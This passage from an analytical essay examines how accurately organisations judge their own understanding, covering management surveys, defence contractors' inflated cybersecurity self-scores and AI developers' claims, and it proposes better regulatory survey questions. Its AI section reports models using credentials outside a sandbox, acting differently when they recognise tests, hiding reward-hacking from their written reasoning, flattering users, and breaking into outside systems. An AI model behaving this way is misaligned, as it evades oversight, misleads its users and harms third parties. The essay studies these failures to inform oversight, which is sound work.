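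That is clearly worse than the 0.29 typical of people rating their own abilities. With a correlation of zero, a regulator using firms' self-ratings to choose which of two to inspect would do no better than choosing at random. The managers had just spent 45 minutes describing how their factories worked, but this did not help, perhaps for the same reason that taking a test did little for Chromik and colleagues' participants until they saw their scores. Bloom and colleagues suspect that most firms had never compared their management with anyone else's.

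The managers' ratings didn't track business results, but they should have if the managers were rating something the interviews didn't measure. The interviews left out innovation, pricing, marketing and finance, as Scur and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager might reasonably call a firm well run because it has brilliant products.

Nor is the unreliability of a single rating enough to explain the result. Suppose that managers' real opinions had a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of management, and that the reliabilities were only 0.3 for the self-rating and 0.5 for the interview score. The observed correlation would be

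0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.19,

which would be easy to detect among 4,000 firms.

The managers knew a good deal about their factories. Strangers could use the managers' descriptions to produce scores that matched the firms' accounts. One extra point on the management score was associated with as much additional output as a 25% larger workforce. But the managers could not turn what they knew into an accurate overall verdict, which is what the British regulators asked firms for.

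### When colleagues disagree

Researchers have also measured how far people in the same organisation agree on specific questions. In *International data on measuring management practices*, Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2016) describe a questionnaire they designed with the US Census Bureau. Managers chose from fixed answers to questions such as how often their plant tracked performance, with options including hourly, daily, weekly and never. At about 500 plants, two managers completed it, and their answers had a correlation of about 0.5, which implies that roughly half the variation in a single manager's answers was error.

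Bloom, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Do CEOs Know Best?*, compared answers from people further apart in the hierarchy. They used data from 906 Chinese manufacturers, where the chief executive, up to three other managers and up to seven workers answered similar questions about how the firm was run. The survey team drew names at random from each firm's list of employees. This matters because the World Bank had earlier tried to reach random workers through their managers, but gave up because the managers tended to pick people who thought well of the firm.

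| Answers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two people scoring the same interview | 0.887 |
| Two plant managers at one firm, interviewed separately | 0.51 |
| Two managers at one plant, filling in the same questionnaire | about 0.5 |
| A Chinese firm's chief executive and another of its managers | 0.267 |
| A Chinese firm's chief executive and one of its workers | 0.237 |

If half the variation in each set of answers were random error and the chief executive and managers otherwise agreed completely, their answers would correlate at 0.5. The actual correlation, 0.267, is about half that, so they really did see the firm differently. By the formula for comparing two ratings, when a chief executive scored the firm above the median, a manager did so only about 59% of the time.

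Averaging several people's answers makes the result more repeatable, but not always more accurate. If any two people's answers have a correlation of 0.25, the average of four people's answers has a reliability of (4 × 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25), or 0.57, compared with 0.25 for one person. But VoxChina's *Do CEOs Know Best?*, a summary of the Chinese research, reports that the average of several managers' or workers' scores usually predicted a firm's performance no better than the chief executive's score alone.

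The chief executive's advantage was small. The other managers' scores did just as well on employment growth, for instance. The questions also concerned targets, monitoring and rewards, which chief executives help to set. They are much less likely to know what a bank's software does with blank entries. Four executives who have all read the same summary could agree perfectly about that and still know less than one engineer.

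Disagreement is therefore useful to a regulator. If a bank's executive answers "complete understanding" and its model validator answers "partial", either the executive is missing something or the validator is being modest. The regulator would miss this disagreement if it saw only the average of the two answers or asked only one person.

### Knowledge that belongs to somebody else

A key informant has to estimate what other people know, and it is hard to do this without feeling that some of the knowledge is one's own. In experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, people claimed to understand invented phenomena better when they were told that scientists understood them. The experiments show how large this effect is and when it occurs.

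Sloman and Rabb ran four online experiments with nearly 700 people, according to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016). Participants read brief descriptions of discoveries such as a new kind of glowing rock or a weather system that rained helium. In the first experiment, 69 people rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The average was 2.42 for descriptions in which scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 for those in which scientists did not.

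The second experiment, with 106 people, is the most relevant to AI suppliers. In one condition, participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon but that the government was keeping the explanation secret. Participants rated their own understanding at 1.93 on average when the scientists could share the explanation, 1.77 when it was secret, and 1.63 when the scientists didn't understand the phenomenon. Other people's knowledge made participants feel more knowledgeable mainly when they could in principle have asked for it.

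In a third experiment, with 244 people, describing the phenomena as simple or complex didn't change the effect. It should have if participants thought they were supposed to claim understanding, or were rating how understandable the phenomenon was. In the fourth, the researchers reminded 257 people that a description is not an explanation. Their ratings were still higher when scientists understood the phenomenon, though only by 0.2 points (2.10 against 1.90). Fullerton, Sloman and Chan report in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture* that the effect also appeared in China, as they had predicted.

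The effect is small, and all these ratings are close to the bottom of the scale. Hardly anyone claimed to understand helium rain well. If people judge AI in the same way, a supplier's expertise might turn a few answers of "no understanding" into "partial understanding", but would rarely produce a false claim of complete understanding. However, the experiments last only minutes, while staff who attend a supplier's briefings for three years have much longer to start thinking of its knowledge as their own.

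The second experiment suggests that the risk varies with the vendor. A vendor that publishes detailed documentation and answers questions within a day may leave customers feeling that they understand its product, even if they haven't read the documentation. A vendor that treats its model as a trade secret should produce less of this false confidence. A regulator could test this by asking customers of both kinds of vendor to rate their understanding of the product and then predict what it will do.

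### Understanding that no single employee has

An organisation can sometimes understand what none of its members understands alone. Suppose a software engineer at the imaginary bank knows that its software turns blanks into zeros. A modeller knows that a zero for missed payments lowers the predicted risk, and someone in debt collection has noticed that many recent arrivals in Britain are falling behind on payments. Together these facts explain the losses, but no one person knows all three.

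Whether the bank understands the fault depends on whether the three people share what they know. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski points out that understanding comes in degrees, and suggests measuring it by how much control it gives over the thing understood. The same measure works for a group. If all three people attend a monthly review of losses, they can put the facts together and correct the data. If they never meet, the losses will continue, and the bank doesn't understand the fault, even though the three could have worked it out together.

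After the meeting, at least one person understands the whole fault, and for a fault this simple, the understanding belongs to that person and not to the bank. But a large bank may run dozens of models, and nobody will ever know all the relevant facts at once. A regulator cares whether the right people will find each other when the next fault appears, which depends on the bank's routines and records as well as on individual knowledge.

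A supplier's engineer might provide one of the missing facts, but the bank can't rely on this unless the contract requires the supplier to help. Even then, the help can end with the contract, and a supplier with hundreds of customers may not put this bank's problem first.

To find out whether the bank has a working way to pool its knowledge, the executive who completes a regulator's form can ask when the bank last traced a fault and who was involved.

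### Reasons to claim more or less

Even an informant who has found all this out may not report it on the form. Someone in legal or communications may edit the answer, and the organisation has to deal with any consequences of giving it.

Sales and contracts mostly encourage organisations to claim more understanding. A software company may lose a bank's order if it admits that it can't predict when its product will fail. Concern for reputation has the same effect, especially if competitors all claim full understanding. Inside the organisation, though, a head of risk who wants three more analysts has a reason to report that understanding is only partial.

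Legal liability can make a vague answer the safest one for an executive asked how well they understand an AI model. Under Britain's senior managers regime, regulators can hold named executives personally responsible for what their part of a firm does. David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority told the Treasury Committee that, with AI too, "somebody is on the hook". An executive who has signed a statement of complete understanding will find it hard to claim to be surprised when the model goes wrong, but one who has admitted to understanding it only partially will have to explain why the bank was using it.

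The strength of these pressures depends on whether anyone checks the organisation's answer. Geale also told the committee that he would not expect supervisors to examine individual models. They would look at what a firm had intended and what happened to its customers, including complaints. This is a sensible way to catch harm, but a firm that overstates its understanding may go unchallenged until its customers have been harmed.

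An anonymous survey removes most of the reward for exaggerating and most of the risk in admitting gaps in understanding. It also removes the penalty for carelessness, so respondents have little reason to check their answers with engineers. Anonymity doesn't correct sincere mistakes either, so it helps most where people in an organisation privately know that its official answers are too generous. Employees at AI companies, for instance, have sometimes given reporters a bleaker account than their employers give in public.

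### American defence contractors' scores

American defence contractors are one case where self-reports affect money and outsiders can check them. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must put in place 110 security controls, such as restrictions on who can log in. Each company scores itself and sends the result to the Pentagon. A company with every control in place scores 110. It loses points for each missing control, with larger deductions for the most important ones, so the lowest possible score is −203.

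In January 2021 a Massachusetts company called MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the correct score was −142, a difference of 246 points on a 313-point scale. The company admitted both facts in a March 2025 settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* adds that the company had failed to implement 78% of the required measures, or about 86 of the 110.

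The admissions don't show whether the person who filed the score of 104 believed it. Until that month, the company had no consolidated written plan describing how it protected each of its systems, so it may have had little to base a score on. It had also used an outside firm to host its email since 2018 without making sure the firm met the required security standards. Both facts fit an honest but badly informed answer, although the government alleged that the company knew it was breaking the rules.

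The company knew by July 2022 that the 104 was wrong, but left it in the Pentagon's records for another 11 months and corrected it three months after the government sent a subpoena. An official answer can stay wrong long after people inside the organisation have learned the truth, because somebody has to decide to change it and accept the consequences.

The whistleblower who began the case was the company's head of security, according to Foley & Lardner. American law allows private individuals to sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and to keep part of what it recovers, in this case $851,000. That gives employees who disagree with an official answer a strong reason to come forward. People who contradict British banks' answers about AI have no comparable reward.

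Between 2018 and 2023, the Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, issued five reports on other contractors' inconsistent use of the required controls. In one, it warned that such weaknesses could remain undetected without a way of assessing existing contractors. The auditors examined the controls directly, so their reports don't measure how accurate the contractors' self-scores were. The office has also supported five investigations of contractors and grant recipients suspected of fraudulently attesting that they complied.

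According to the consultancy ITG, the Pentagon's scoring rules give contractors' self-scores a low level of confidence because the contractors produce them. The Pentagon planned to address this by requiring many more contractors that handle sensitive information to have an independent assessment from 10 November 2026. But Steptoe's *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026) explains that the Pentagon suspended that requirement on 13 July and kept the self-assessments.

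The Pentagon suspended phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements because of their cost. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research suggested the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work, and that estimates of the cost to small businesses exceeded $7 billion. Certification was still on hold after the Pentagon received 997 replies to a consultation, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. Shaw's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* describes a 2025 audit which found that the Pentagon had not properly checked whether the certifiers were eligible to do the job.

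US defence contractors have been reporting higher scores but trusting them less. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors in May 2026. Their average self-score was 51, up from 33 in 2025, but the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell to 65%, down from 94% in 2024 and 89% in 2025. Only 1% felt completely prepared for certification.

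The contractors gave these answers to a market research company, not to the Pentagon, which may have made it easier to admit doubt. Their falling confidence could mean that scores have become more inflated. It could equally mean that firms preparing for outside assessors looked harder at their own systems and found problems, in which case the less confident firms may be better informed. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells security services to contractors and benefits if they worry.

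### Why scandals cannot give an error rate

The MORSECORP case became public because an outsider had measured the true score, an employee was willing to sue, and the government thought the claim worth pursuing. A moderately wrong score at a company with contented staff would probably never have become public. The case therefore does not show that most self-scores are inflated, or that they are typically off by hundreds of points.

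Suppose that 10,000 contractors each file a score and five cases of badly inflated scores become public. There would be five cases if 500 scores were badly inflated and 1% of those came to light, or if 5,000 were and 0.1% came to light. The number of public cases therefore doesn't show whether one score in 20 is badly inflated or half are.

The settlements also reveal only scores that were too high, because the government has no reason to sue a contractor for scoring itself too low. The inspector general's reports can't show how often self-scores are wrong either, unless the auditors chose contractors at random and compared their scores with the auditors' own findings. The Pentagon could learn much more about self-scores in general by independently assessing a random sample of a few hundred contractors.

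The comparison with AI also has limits. An assessor can show that a contractor's score is wrong by checking the 110 controls it is based on. It would be harder to prove that a bank does not completely understand its AI, so the bank risks less by exaggerating. But it also has less to gain, because it doesn't lose a contract by answering "partial understanding".

### What self-reports are good for

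The strongest argument for self-reports is that most organisations would otherwise go unexamined. The Census Bureau's questionnaire cost about $1.2 million for 35,000 responses, or about $35 each, according to Bloom and colleagues. Interviews in the style of the World Management Survey cost between $400 and $500 each, so the same money would have bought fewer than 3,000. The questionnaire was compulsory, and about 80% of the plants responded, compared with between 0.1% and 13% of firms in the ordinary surveys that Scur and colleagues cite.

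Answers that are easy to collect can be fairly good when the questions are specific. At American plants, managers' answers about particular practices predicted future performance about as well as a standard measure of productivity. In China, answers from chief executives, managers and workers were all related to how well the firm was doing. The plant managers did much worse when they had to give their whole firm a single mark.

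Organisations also admit weaknesses, sometimes even at the risk of losing work. In CyberSheath's surveys of defence contractors, the average self-score first rose above zero in 2025. Before then, a typical contractor reported a score more than 100 points below what its contracts required.

Self-reports may be most useful for comparing systems within one organisation, because an informant who overstates the organisation's understanding of every system can still rank the systems correctly. British firms' answers in 2026 have a sensible order, since 77% claimed deep knowledge of in-house systems and 24% claimed it of third-party ones. A supervisor could start with the systems that a bank says it understands least.

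That order may partly reflect what everyone assumes about bought-in software rather than what the firms have learned about their own. A supervisor could test whether the ratings are informative by checking whether, among a bank's in-house systems, those it rates lowest later cause the most unexpected failures.

Outsiders can also hold an organisation to a precise self-report. The consultant's score of −142 was so damaging because MORSECORP had already filed a score of 104 on the same scale.

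## What AI developers say about their own models and what incidents show

AI developers choose the training data, run the training and can test the resulting models however they like. They ought to know the gaps in their understanding better than a bank that rents a chatbot, which can blame such gaps on its supplier. Developers openly admit that they don't know how their models work inside, but they can still misjudge which failures to expect from a particular model. The best evidence on whether they do comes from cases in which a developer's expectations proved wrong.

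### Admitting ignorance in general

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it is usually accurate but occasionally wrong.

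Amodei also estimated how much remains unknown. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", patterns inside a model that each correspond to a concept, in the medium-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found about 3% at most. They had traced only a few "circuits", the chains of features that lead from a question to an answer, and expected to find millions. In one, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas triggers the feature for Texas, which leads to the answer, Austin.

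Amodei argued that these gaps in mechanistic understanding also prevent developers from meaningfully predicting harmful behaviour, so they struggle to rule it out. This is too strong as a general rule, because people can learn to predict a system by watching it for long enough. The argument is more convincing for deception, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever people are watching. Amodei compared testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists.

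The admission is probably accurate, but a customer learns little from it about Anthropic in particular. Every developer of large language models has the same problem, so none of them loses much business by admitting it. The admission also supported Amodei's arguments for more research into models' internals and for limits on chip exports to China. He added in the essay that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations.

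Even so, if a firm in the British survey claimed deep knowledge of a rented language model and meant that it knew how the model works inside, it was claiming more than the head of a company that trains such models claims in the essay.

Amodei also made more specific statements that can be checked against later events. Anthropic aimed for research on models' internals to detect most problems reliably by 2027, although Amodei was only willing to bet strongly on something similar within five to ten years. In April 2025, he wrote that models had shown unexpected behaviour, but none that had yet become a major concern. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in an independent investigation that August.

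### Assurances about a particular model

Developers also publish specific assurances about the risks of their models. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models were poor at deception on complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals. The company added that it was not highly confident in its efforts to draw out the relevant abilities during testing. Claims like these are more useful than a rating of "partial understanding" because evidence could show them to be false.

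Anthropic made a similar assurance in November 2026, when it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports one of the tests behind this rating. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

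But Mythos 5.2 also produced more remarks that it might be in a test than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines further figures from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had affected the model's behaviour. It found strong signs of this in 43% of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

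The objection in cheema's essay is that Anthropic published little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1% of test scenarios, never does so when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves exactly as it would in real use. If it recognises 43% of the tests, its real rate of misbehaviour is

0.031 / (1 − 0.43) = 5.4%.

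If the model recognises 95% of the tests, the real rate is 62%. Neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 3.1% and the 43% come from different tests. Recognising a test could also have the opposite effect, if a model takes more risks when its surroundings seem unreal. Without knowing the size or even the direction of the effect, readers can't correct the 3.1%.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disagree about whether newer models behave better in tests because of improved training or because they recognise the tests. Both explanations fit the results so far, but they predict different behaviour in use, so it would be risky to rely on the test results until someone has settled the question.

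### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The company expected the change to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance, but the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

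By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests of a new model generally looked good before launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

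The trial with users was weaker evidence than it appeared because it was not independent of the model's training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged the finished model partly by the same kind of ratings in the trial. If people enjoy flattery, this training makes a model more flattering, and users in the trial then rate it more highly for that. The testers' impressions were more independent, but much vaguer.

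People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But this work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI therefore had some of the knowledge it needed, but no routine for bringing it to the people who made the launch decision.

Companies shouldn't always trust their testers' instincts, because many objections could be false alarms. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If one update in ten is harmful, and testers object to 90% of harmful updates and 30% of harmless ones, then out of 100 updates they would object to 9 harmful ones and 27 harmless ones. Three-quarters of their objections would be false alarms. Investigating every objection might still be worthwhile for a product with 500 million users, but cancelling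 the launch each time would not be.

OpenAI was also unsure of the cause. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes its first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI explained more fully that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seemed to have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

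OpenAI called this an early assessment. It could have tested the explanation by retraining the model without each change in turn, but the fuller account describes no such experiment. OpenAI sensibly fixed the problem for users by restoring the old version, but doing so didn't require knowing what went wrong with the new one, so the fix is poor evidence of mechanistic understanding.

### Bugs that Anthropic's tests missed

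Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in the ordinary software that runs Claude made its answers worse for some users. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to complain in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

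One of the bugs, which began on 5 August, at first sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic between servers, which accidentally made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even a low error rate affects many people who use a product heavily. If each message had independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The errors actually clustered, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. Some users therefore got a long run of bad answers,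 while others saw nothing wrong and may not have understood the complaints.

Anthropic's tests did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Random variation also hides small problems. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model normally gets 80% right. The standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the answers come from the wrong servers and only 40% of those are right, the score falls by 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from random variation. If 16% came from the wrong servers, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which would be obvious, but only if the test used the same servers as customers. Anthropic has said it will now run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

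The most instructive bug was one whose cause engineers thought they had already found. A language model writes by calculating the probability of each possible next word, or part of a word, and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that some of its systems occasionally dropped the most probable word, and wrote a patch to work around this. Its engineers later traced the fault to rounding. Different steps of the calculation used different levels of precision, so the word ranked most probable could differ from one step to another.

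In late August 2025 Anthropic released new code to fix the rounding and removed the old patch "because we believed we'd solved the root cause". The patch had been hiding another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the system processed together. The engineers' explanation was good enough to justify new code, and if asked that week whether they understood the fault, they would probably have sincerely said yes. But the explanation was incomplete, and they found out only because they acted on it.

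Anthropic eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the deeper bug and sent it to the engineers responsible for the shortcut. Because it could reproduce the bug, Anthropic had much better evidence that it had found the cause than OpenAI had for sycophancy. However, Anthropic suspected that the same bug had affected Sonnet 4 and could not reproduce it there, but reversed the change for that model as a precaution.

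The share of requests that were misdirected also depended on where customers bought the model. For Sonnet 4, it peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's. On Google's cloud, fewer than one in 250,000 requests were misdirected. A bank that had tested Sonnet 4 through one supplier could not have assumed it would behave the same through another.

### A penalty that hid the cheating

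Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to check for cheating. For example, a model might write code that passes its tests without doing what the code is for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such cheating to a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small run that did not contribute to any model Google released. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

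Suppose there were 100 cases of cheating in some period at the start of training. About 89 would have been mentioned in the reasoning and 11 would not. If the number of cases rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end, with about 80 mentioned and 46 not. Unmentioned cheating would have roughly quadrupled, but a developer who looked only for suspicious words in the reasoning would have wrongly reported an improvement.

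In a comparable Google run, whatever applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The comparison is evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although each condition had only one run and the two may have differed in other ways. Google used the episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. It had found the problem in its own records, tested an explanation and published figures that reflected poorly on its methods.

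### A result that surprised researchers

A survey about a different failure gives reason to doubt that developers would have anticipated some of these failures by asking more experts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about the flaws. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming as well. For instance, they gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

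Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Their task should have been easier than anticipating a failure before a launch, because they didn't have to think of the possibility themselves. However, they rated surprise rather than probability, so the survey can't show how well calibrated they were, and they were not assessing models they had built. The survey does suggest that the whole field, not just one careless company, lacked the knowledge to predict this failure.

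### What employees say

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

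OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Neither reply contradicts what the employees said about how hard the models are to control. Some of the companies' leaders had already said something similar in public. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment (making models behave as intended) wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The clearest disagreement was about what to do next and whether executives would do it.

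The article can't show what a typical employee thinks. Worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. "Many" could mean 50 people or 1,000, and some of the sources did not work at either company. But anonymous employees have less reason than a spokesperson to sound reassuring, and they were describing models that few outsiders could test. A regulator who read only the system cards of released models would learn nothing about the models that worry employees most.

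### Failures that become public and successes that don't

We can't calculate an error rate from these incidents, just as we can't from the defence contractors' settlements, because a company writes a long public explanation when a launch goes wrong but rarely when one goes as expected. Anthropic remarked that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its systems. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and if the others behaved as the company expected, its record was much better than the sycophancy case suggests.

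But some failures go unreported because nobody notices them. A slightly sycophantic update might have pleased users and stayed in place. Companies can miss serious problems even when they search for them. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and reported three cases of unauthorised access by its models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth that the first search had missed. Outsiders sometimes find problems first. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 that the government's testers had already made public.

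The incidents still show that a developer's good test results don't rule out a serious fault. OpenAI had automated tests, expert testers and a trial with users, and Anthropic had automated tests, spot checks and gradual releases. Both problems became clear only after the products had reached the public.

The incidents also do not show that developers are worse than their customers at judging how well they understand their AI systems. Developers have published detailed accounts of their mistakes, whereas the British surveys did not ask banks for such accounts. A fair comparison would ask a developer and a bank to predict how the same model will respond to the same new inputs, and to say how confident they are. The developer might do better on questions from the general public, and the bank on questions from its own customers.

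## How to write better survey questions

Examining every organisation's AI would be expensive, so regulators will go on sending questionnaires. They can still learn more from the answers by changing the questions. In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA in effect asked each British financial firm:

> How would you describe your firm's understanding of the AI technologies it uses?

Suppose two banks with similar lending models both answer "complete understanding" to a regulator's survey. One bank's software turns blank payment records into zeros. The other bank found and fixed the same fault last year. The regulator can't tell from their answers which bank still has the fault.

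### One system and one ability

The two banks may have been thinking of different systems, or of different kinds of understanding. A narrower question removes much of that ambiguity:

> Think of the model your firm uses to decide on personal loans. How well does your firm know which groups of applicants the model's predictions are badly off for? Answer from 1 (not at all) to 7 (we could name every such group).

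Similar questions could cover prediction and repair. People judge their specific abilities somewhat better than their general ones, as Zell and Krizan found, but narrow wording only partly solves the problem. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) studied what to do when people interpret the same question differently. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, they note that survey researchers had long tried writing more concrete questions, with "uneven success".

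Asking narrow questions about each system also makes a survey longer. A bank with 39 AI systems would face 117 questions if the regulator asked three about each. The regulator could ask about only one or two systems, but it should choose them from the firm's list itself, because a bank would naturally pick the ones it knows best. If it draws one system at random from each firm, it has to weight the answers by how many systems each firm runs. Otherwise a small lender's only chatbot would count as much as a large bank's 49 systems.

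### An explanation before the rating

> Before you give a rating, describe one kind of applicant the model is likely to get wrong. In about 100 words, explain step by step what leads to the wrong prediction.

Trying to explain something usually lowers people's ratings of their own understanding, but doesn't necessarily make the ratings more accurate. The explanation is more useful to the regulator than the rating, because someone outside the firm can mark it. Marking one explanation from each of the 196 firms in the 2026 survey would take about 16 hours, at five minutes per explanation.

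A manager can now ask a chatbot for a fluent paragraph on how credit models fail, and a grader might give it full marks. The regulator can make this harder by asking for facts that only the firm's own records contain.

### The last failure

> When did your firm last discover that this model was performing poorly for a particular group of applicants? Who discovered the problem, how did they discover it, and what did the firm change? If your firm has never discovered such a problem, which of its checks would have revealed one?

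Interviewers for the World Management Survey got informative answers by asking managers for examples. A made-up example of a failure is easier to check than a generous rating, which is only an opinion. The respondent would have to invent the date, who discovered the failure and how it was repaired, and a supervisor could ask to see any of these in the records.

The last sentence of the question matters most. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) warns that organisations can report only the breaches they have detected, so the survey may underestimate the true number. Counts of AI failures have the same problem. Suppose two banks' models each have ten serious faults. One bank has careful analysts, who find eight. The other never looks and finds none. If the regulator counted only reported failures, the careless bank would look better.

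Firms may also keep quiet about failures they have found. DSIT thinks that organisations may give flattering answers about cyber security, and that those with serious incidents may be less willing to take part, although it has no direct evidence of this. DSIT promises respondents anonymity, but a supervisor can't do so if it wants to follow up on their answers.

DSIT's questionnaire also prompts interviewers to check doubtful answers on the spot, such as a reported ransom payment of less than £10. Interviewers in a survey about AI could do the same when a firm rates its knowledge at 6 or 7 but names neither a failure nor a check that could have found one.

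Answers in the respondent's own words take time to record. In the pilot for DSIT's *AI cyber security survey* (2024), businesses described their security practices for AI freely, and the researchers then turned the most common replies into a list of ready-made answers. This works on the telephone if the interviewer doesn't read the list aloud. On an online form, respondents would see the list, so a bank with poor practices would learn from it what good practice looks like.

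### Invented terms

> How familiar are you with each of these methods for checking a lending model? Answer from 1 (never heard of it) to 5 (very familiar). Shapley values; population stability index; reject inference; Averley drift ratio...

The Averley drift ratio is an invented term, meant to catch respondents who claim to know it. Delroy Paulhus and a colleague devised this kind of trap in 1990, according to the University of British Columbia's *The Over-Claiming Technique (OCT)*. Their lists of general knowledge mixed real items, such as hydroponics, with invented ones, such as "cholarine". In the version used in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004), 20% of the items were invented.

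The method separates knowledge from the habit of claiming it. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) therefore describes it as measuring self-enhancement independently of ability. Suppose a list has eight real terms and two invented ones. One manager claims to know all ten, and another claims to know six of the real terms and neither invented one. A simple knowledge score subtracts the percentage of invented terms claimed from the percentage of real terms claimed. The first manager scores 100% − 100% = 0%, and the second scores 75% − 0% = 75%. If the list had contained only real terms, the first manager would have scored higher.

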